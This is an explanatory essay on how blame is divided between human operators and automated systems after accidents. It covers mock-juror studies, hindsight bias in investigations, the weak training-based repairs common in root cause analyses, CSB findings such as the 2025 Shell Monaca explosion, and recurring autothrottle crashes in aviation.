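Avery's bail experiment is better evidence of bias because it has a comparison group. Participants read about a judge who set bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Avery told half of his 130 participants that an AI had recommended the amount, and the other half that a human expert had. The judge's duties were the same in both versions. Participants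 rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. The second average is not reliably different from 50, which represents equal fault.

The same judge received more of the fault for the same decision when the adviser was a machine. Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone predicts this, since the judge had equal control in both versions. She explains the pattern by arguing that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. That fits less well here, because the participants had no reason to protect a bail program. Avery suggests instead that people look for someone capable of doing wrong. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and gave somewhat more fault to those they rated higher. Avery's explanation is plausible,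 but an AI differs from a human expert in other ways that might also affect blame.

Avery then repeated the AI version with 80 people and gave half of them a summary of research on how badly people perform after a handover. That half averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. The summary included the explicit claim that handovers set the recipient up for failure, which came close to giving participants the answer. Jurors in a real trial might hear the same research from one expert witness and a rebuttal from another.

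### When the driver and the car both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies on cars with two drivers. The primary driver controls the car, and the secondary driver watches and is supposed to correct mistakes. In some versions a person drove and a machine watched, and in others the roles were reversed. The car always killed a pedestrian (in one study, five). Participants rated each driver separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily, which Avery's single scale did not allow.

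Sometimes only the secondary driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian when the car had been on a safe course. Participants then put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating. In other versions both erred, because the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human more:

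| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A short description in which the car had to hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

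The fifth study repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample of Americans, and the effect shrank by three-quarters, to 2.6 points. The standard error implies a true difference of roughly one to four points. The machine's blame rating was about 66, so participants blamed both drivers heavily and the human only slightly more. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with car makers when both driver and car have erred. Jurors come from the general public, so such a small gap in a representative sample is weak support for that prediction.

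A different comparison supports them better. In the first study, when a machine hit the pedestrian and a second machine failed to intervene, participants rated the first machine's blame at 68. When the secondary driver was a person, they rated it at 57, about 11 points lower, although the machine had done the same thing. If jurors reason this way, a manufacturer can reduce its share of the blame by assigning a person to supervise, even if that person has no realistic chance to help. The nationally representative study did not include this comparison, so the size of the effect among the general public is unknown.

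### What a short scenario leaves out

In these scenarios, the experimenter tells participants that the secondary driver stayed on course instead of swerving. A real investigator has to find out whether that person could see the pedestrian, how many seconds remained and what the car had displayed. Participants who know none of this can only judge the driver by role. Awad and Levine add that the public hears emotional details and other people's opinions about real crashes. Avery points out that jurors deliberate, and that discussion sometimes pushes a group towards a more extreme view than its members started with.

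A 2006 accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess shows how much the missing details can matter. In a short version, the second mate switched off the automatic navigation system, steered by hand and made the ship heel 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Most of Avery's participants would presumably blame him.

Strauch (2017), who had retired from the NTSB, gives a fuller account in a review of accidents since Bainbridge's paper. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, and the ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on how far the system could turn the rudder, which made the wandering worse. They then handed over the watch and left the bridge. Within minutes the ship was making large turns that the second mate had no way to explain. He took manual control, as operators usually learn to do with automation they don't understand,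 but his steering made the turns larger. Investigators listed the senior officers' settings, their departure before the ship was steady, and inadequate training as contributing factors.

In the longer account, the second mate is still at fault because he steered the wrong way. But it also identifies two people who had more control over the situation than he did, and a repair (better training on the navigation system) that the short version would not suggest.

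### How investigators settle on a cause

Investigators have far more information than mock jurors, but they also know how the incident ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of several outcomes. He first told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This hindsight bias makes an operator's wrong guess look less reasonable than it was.

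In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. As Strauch recounts, the operators thought the cause was column separation, a gap that can form in the oil where a pipeline crosses hills. The usual remedy is to pump harder. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped.

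The alarms look like obvious signs of a leak to someone who knows about the rupture. But the operators had a familiar, harmless explanation for them, and the supervisors they consulted accepted it. An investigator can correct for hindsight by finding out what had caused such alarms in previous months. If the cause was nearly always column separation, the first diagnosis was reasonable. The second attempt at pumping is harder to defend, because the first had not solved the problem. Hindsight bias is a reason to judge each decision on what was known at the time, but some decisions still look poor by that standard.

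Information about the people involved can also mislead investigators. In *Investigating Industrial Investigation*, MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) asked students and professional investigators to investigate a simulated workplace accident. Some participants had information about a worker's safety history, and others about the history of a piece of equipment. This background biased their judgements, and they also tended to favour human explanations. Teaching participants about tunnel vision reduced the bias. The professionals made more sophisticated decisions than the students.

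A worker with five previous violations is probably more likely to have broken a rule than a colleague with none. But the record can't establish what the worker did on the day of the incident, and an investigator who reads it first may stop examining the machine too soon. It would be safer to form an explanation from the physical evidence first, then check it against the record.

The instructions that investigators follow have a similar influence. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals used in Sweden and summed up their argument as "what you look for is what you find". Each manual rests on a model, possibly unstated, of how accidents happen. The model determines what evidence investigators collect, and they can only find causes in that evidence. If a manual has a page of questions about training and none about how the owner chose the equipment,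 its users will report many training problems and few purchasing problems.

The investigation of the Boeing 747 that dived towards the Pacific in 1985 may be an example. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly and suggested he could have avoided the dive by taking manual control as soon as the engine lost power. Strauch notes that they did not discuss how hard it is to monitor an autopilot for hours, although Bainbridge had already published her paper. Their criticism of the captain was accurate, but an investigator who asked only whether he had monitored his instruments would have no reason to ask whether anyone could have done so reliably at the end of a long flight.

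### From the cause to the repair

Awad and Levine give an example of how blame can delay repairs across an entire industry. Before the 1960s, American car makers had little liability when a crash injured the people inside, because the crash counted as the driver's fault. They therefore had little reason to design cars that protected occupants, and by this account they improved their designs only after new laws required cars to be "crashworthy". Drivers may well have caused most of the crashes, but a padded dashboard would have protected people regardless of who was at fault.

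The way a report describes an accident can also change what readers want to repair. In *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018), people who read different versions of a report on the same accident proposed different corrective actions. They did not have to pay for their proposals or carry them out, and managers who do might be less influenced by the wording.

News coverage can alter the message further. In 2004 an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois killed five workers after an operator mistakenly opened a valve on a pressurised vessel. The trade magazine EHS Today (2007) headlined its article "CSB: Human Error Caused Formosa Blast". But the article also reports that, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), Formosa and the plant's previous owner both knew such a release could be serious and did too little to prevent human error. A manager who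 read only the headline might retrain the operators instead of asking what stops them from opening the wrong valve.

Even investigators who find deeper causes may recommend shallow repairs. In interviews published in 2010, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found that many Swedish investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy. Stopping there saves time and produces advice that someone can follow, but it favours remedies an organisation already knows how to apply, such as another training course.

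After a serious event, many hospitals carry out a *root cause analysis*, an internal investigation that ends with recommendations. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 of these analyses from one American medical centre over eight years. Of these, 106 proposed a total of 731 solutions. More than a third of the solutions were training (20%) or reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%), and another 19.6% were changes to a process.

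Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria by how likely they were to work and last. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. The most common types were training and reviewing or improving a policy or other document. The grades are based on what safety specialists expect to work, not on measured results. Kellogg and colleagues found that the same types of event kept recurring at their medical centre. This is consistent with weak repairs, but a large hospital will have some repeated complications even if its repairs are good.

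Such grades are based on the *hierarchy of controls*. The best option is to remove the hazard. The next best is an engineered control, such as an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous step. Administrative controls, such as training, procedures and warning signs, rank lower because they depend on people remembering and complying every time.

An invented example shows how much more an interlock can reduce mistakes than training. Suppose that operators at a plant line up a set of valves 500 times a year and make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 attempts, or about once every two years. If better training halves the error rate, the interval becomes four years, for as long as people remember the training. If engineers instead install an interlock that fails to block a wrong step one time in 100, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 200 years. Training alone would match this only if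 it reduced the error rate to one in 100,000 attempts.

The example assumes that nobody bypasses the interlock and that it causes no new problems. The valve at Formosa had an interlock, but investigators concluded that the operator had probably bypassed it with an air hose kept for emergencies. On the FMG Nicola, a protective switch stopped a healthy engine in a narrow channel. So engineered controls need maintenance, testing and strict rules on who may override them, and those rules are administrative controls.

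### Shell's Monaca plant

On 4 June 2025 an ethane cracking furnace exploded at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Such a furnace heats ethane until it breaks down into a mixture of gases, including ethylene, the raw material for polyethylene. The explosion started a fire, released cracked gas and caused an estimated $95 million in property damage. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report in September 2026, and CSB's *Accident* (2026) contains two recommendations for the plant.

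One recommendation is for an engineered control that prevents cracked gas from flowing backwards into a furnace "during all modes of furnace operation". The last phrase matters because a safeguard designed for steady running may not protect a furnace during start-up, shutdown or maintenance, when operators are likely to do more by hand.

The CSB's other, broader recommendation was to review the plant's *process hazard analysis*, in which a team lists the ways that operation could go wrong and the safeguards against each. The review should cover the whole ethane cracking unit and find every deviation that the plant addresses solely with administrative controls. Any that could cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage should get an engineered control or an inherently safer design.

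Blaming one operator's mistake would naturally have led to retraining that crew for that task, while blaming the furnace's lack of protection against backflow would have led to one new safeguard. The broader recommendation treats the accident as evidence that people were the only barrier against some serious hazards, so it can prevent kinds of accidents that have not happened yet. It costs more, but the threshold of serious harm limits the cost because the plant can still rely on a procedure where a mistake would do little damage.

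The board had reached similar conclusions before. At a resin plant owned by Yenkin-Majestic in Ohio, an operator broke procedure by adding solvent to a kettle while its stirrer was off. When the stirrer started, the solvent vaporised, and hot resin and vapour escaped and exploded. According to AIHA (2023), the company had no engineered control to stop operators from adding solvent with the stirrer off, and relied on indicators on a computer panel. The kettle's access cover also leaked at 9 pounds per square inch, a weakness that following the procedure would not have fixed. The kettle was known to reach 15, but the company had checked the new cover for leaks only up to 4.

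In 2013, a heat exchanger ruptured at a Williams chemical plant in Louisiana. The company had relied on staff to keep a valve locked open so that pressure could escape. According to ISHN, the board considered this less reliable than fitting a pressure relief valve to the heat exchanger itself, because people can make mistakes.

### Do better attributions mean fewer accidents?

The board has criticised companies for relying on people to avoid dangerous mistakes since at least the Formosa report of 2007, yet it found the same weakness at Monaca nearly twenty years later, which raises doubts about how well its approach works. A good attribution prevents an accident only if the investigators turn it into a good recommendation, the company carries it out, and the repair works. To prevent accidents elsewhere, the recommendation must also reach other companies with the same hazard. Experiments on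 the wording of reports test only the step from attribution to recommendation.

The repeated findings don't prove that the recommendations failed, because the board's files have the same selection problem as other accident reports. A plant that installed a better interlock because of the Formosa report and then ran safely for twenty years would not appear in the files.

Airlines offer a stronger test, because governments publish detailed reports that pilots, airlines and regulators read. Strauch describes three landing accidents over about thirty years in which pilots made what he considers the same error. They relied on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, to control the airspeed and did not check that it was working.

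| Accident | What the autothrottle did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DC-10, New York, 1984 | Malfunctioned | Landed about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway |
| Boeing 737, Amsterdam, 2009 | Malfunctioned | Slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine |
| Boeing 777, San Francisco, 2013 | Changed to a mode that no longer controlled speed | Hit the edge of the runway about 20 knots too slow, killing three |

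Each time, investigators named poor monitoring of airspeed or overreliance on the autothrottle among the causes. Another crew made the mistake in 2009, when the lesson was 25 years old. Reminding pilots to watch their speed had not been enough, as one would expect if the job itself leads to the error.

The 2013 accident also had causes that the pilots could not have corrected by heeding earlier reports. Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed under certain conditions, and neither the pilots nor their instructors knew this. The only sign of the new mode was a small, silent change on a display. The airline also discouraged manual flying, so its pilots had little of the practice that Bainbridge had recommended thirty years earlier.

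But three accidents in thirty years are few compared with the number of airline landings in that time. The error may have become much rarer without disappearing. Strauch calls such repetitions unusual in commercial aviation and reports that accidents overall became less frequent. In 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote in 2017, the country's most recent fatal airline jet accident was the one in San Francisco.

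He credits several changes for the improvement, including more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training. The equipment includes systems that warn pilots early enough to avoid flying into a hillside, and he thinks these have greatly reduced such crashes. This is the clearest example in his review of a repair that appears to have worked, and it gave crews more time to intervene instead of asking them to be more careful. But the other changes happened over the same decades, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to better equipment, let alone to accident reports that better identify causes.

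A direct test would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. If 50 similar plants each had one serious accident every 50 years on average, together they would have about ten in a decade. A repair that halved the risk at every plant would reduce that to about five. But without the repair, there would still be about a 7% chance of five or fewer accidents. Ten years of data would therefore leave some doubt about whether even a very successful repair had worked, and a smaller improvement would be almost impossible to detect.

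Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting the mistakes that come before accidents. A company with many similar sites could install an interlock at half of them and retrain the operators at the other half, then compare how often someone attempts the dangerous step and how often the attempt succeeds. Retraining should reduce the number of attempts if it works, while the interlock should mainly reduce how many succeed. At present, there is good reason to think the named cause influences recommendations, and there are engineering grounds for expecting some recommendations to work better than others, but direct evidence that better attributions reduce accidents is much weaker.

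### How individual accountability can prevent harm

Naming a person can also lead to a useful repair. Strauch describes an airliner that crashed while approaching Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. Its autopilot could follow the flight path precisely, but the pilots had to control the speed. In cloud and light snow, the captain concentrated on the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

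Unlike most pilots, this captain had failed his first examination for first officer, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and later his first examination for captain on this type of aircraft. The director of training at another airline told Strauch's source that about 2% of its pilots failed such examinations. If failures were purely random, only about one pilot in 2,500 would fail both. A colleague said that the captain usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, which would have hidden his difficulty with them. In the 90 days before the accident, he had flown only in good visibility, when it is easier to judge speed.

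An investigator looking only for systemic causes might ignore this record, and the airline would lose a chance to identify other pilots who needed help. Hindsight bias is also a risk, because the captain passed both examinations on his second attempt, and many pilots who fail a test presumably go on to fly safely. The record is a good reason to check such a pilot more often, particularly in bad weather and without the autopilot, but it does not show that anyone should have known he would crash.

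Accountability also affects whether people try to step in. Awad and Levine warn that if drivers expect the machine to take the blame, some may learn not to correct its mistakes. They mention a similar suspicion about judges who rely on risk scores to decide whom to release before trial, because following the score gives them an excuse if the person commits a crime. These are predictions, not findings, but a fallback operator who is never held responsible for failing to act has one less reason to do so.

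Avery thinks people blame operators too much, but he accepts that some operators are negligent. He is therefore wary of making manufacturers automatically liable for every accident that follows a handover. He suggests, among other things, that jurors decide what caused the harm before they decide who is liable, as a federal judge arranged in lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug that parents blamed for birth defects. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the bias against operators.

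In the Columbus accident, holding the captain accountable and changing the aircraft's equipment would have protected different people. An automatic speed control or an earlier low-speed warning could have helped any crew that became distracted on an approach. Closer checks on the captain could have revealed his difficulty with instrument approaches before he had to fly one in snow. Those checks would have helped even on aircraft that the airline could not afford to modify.
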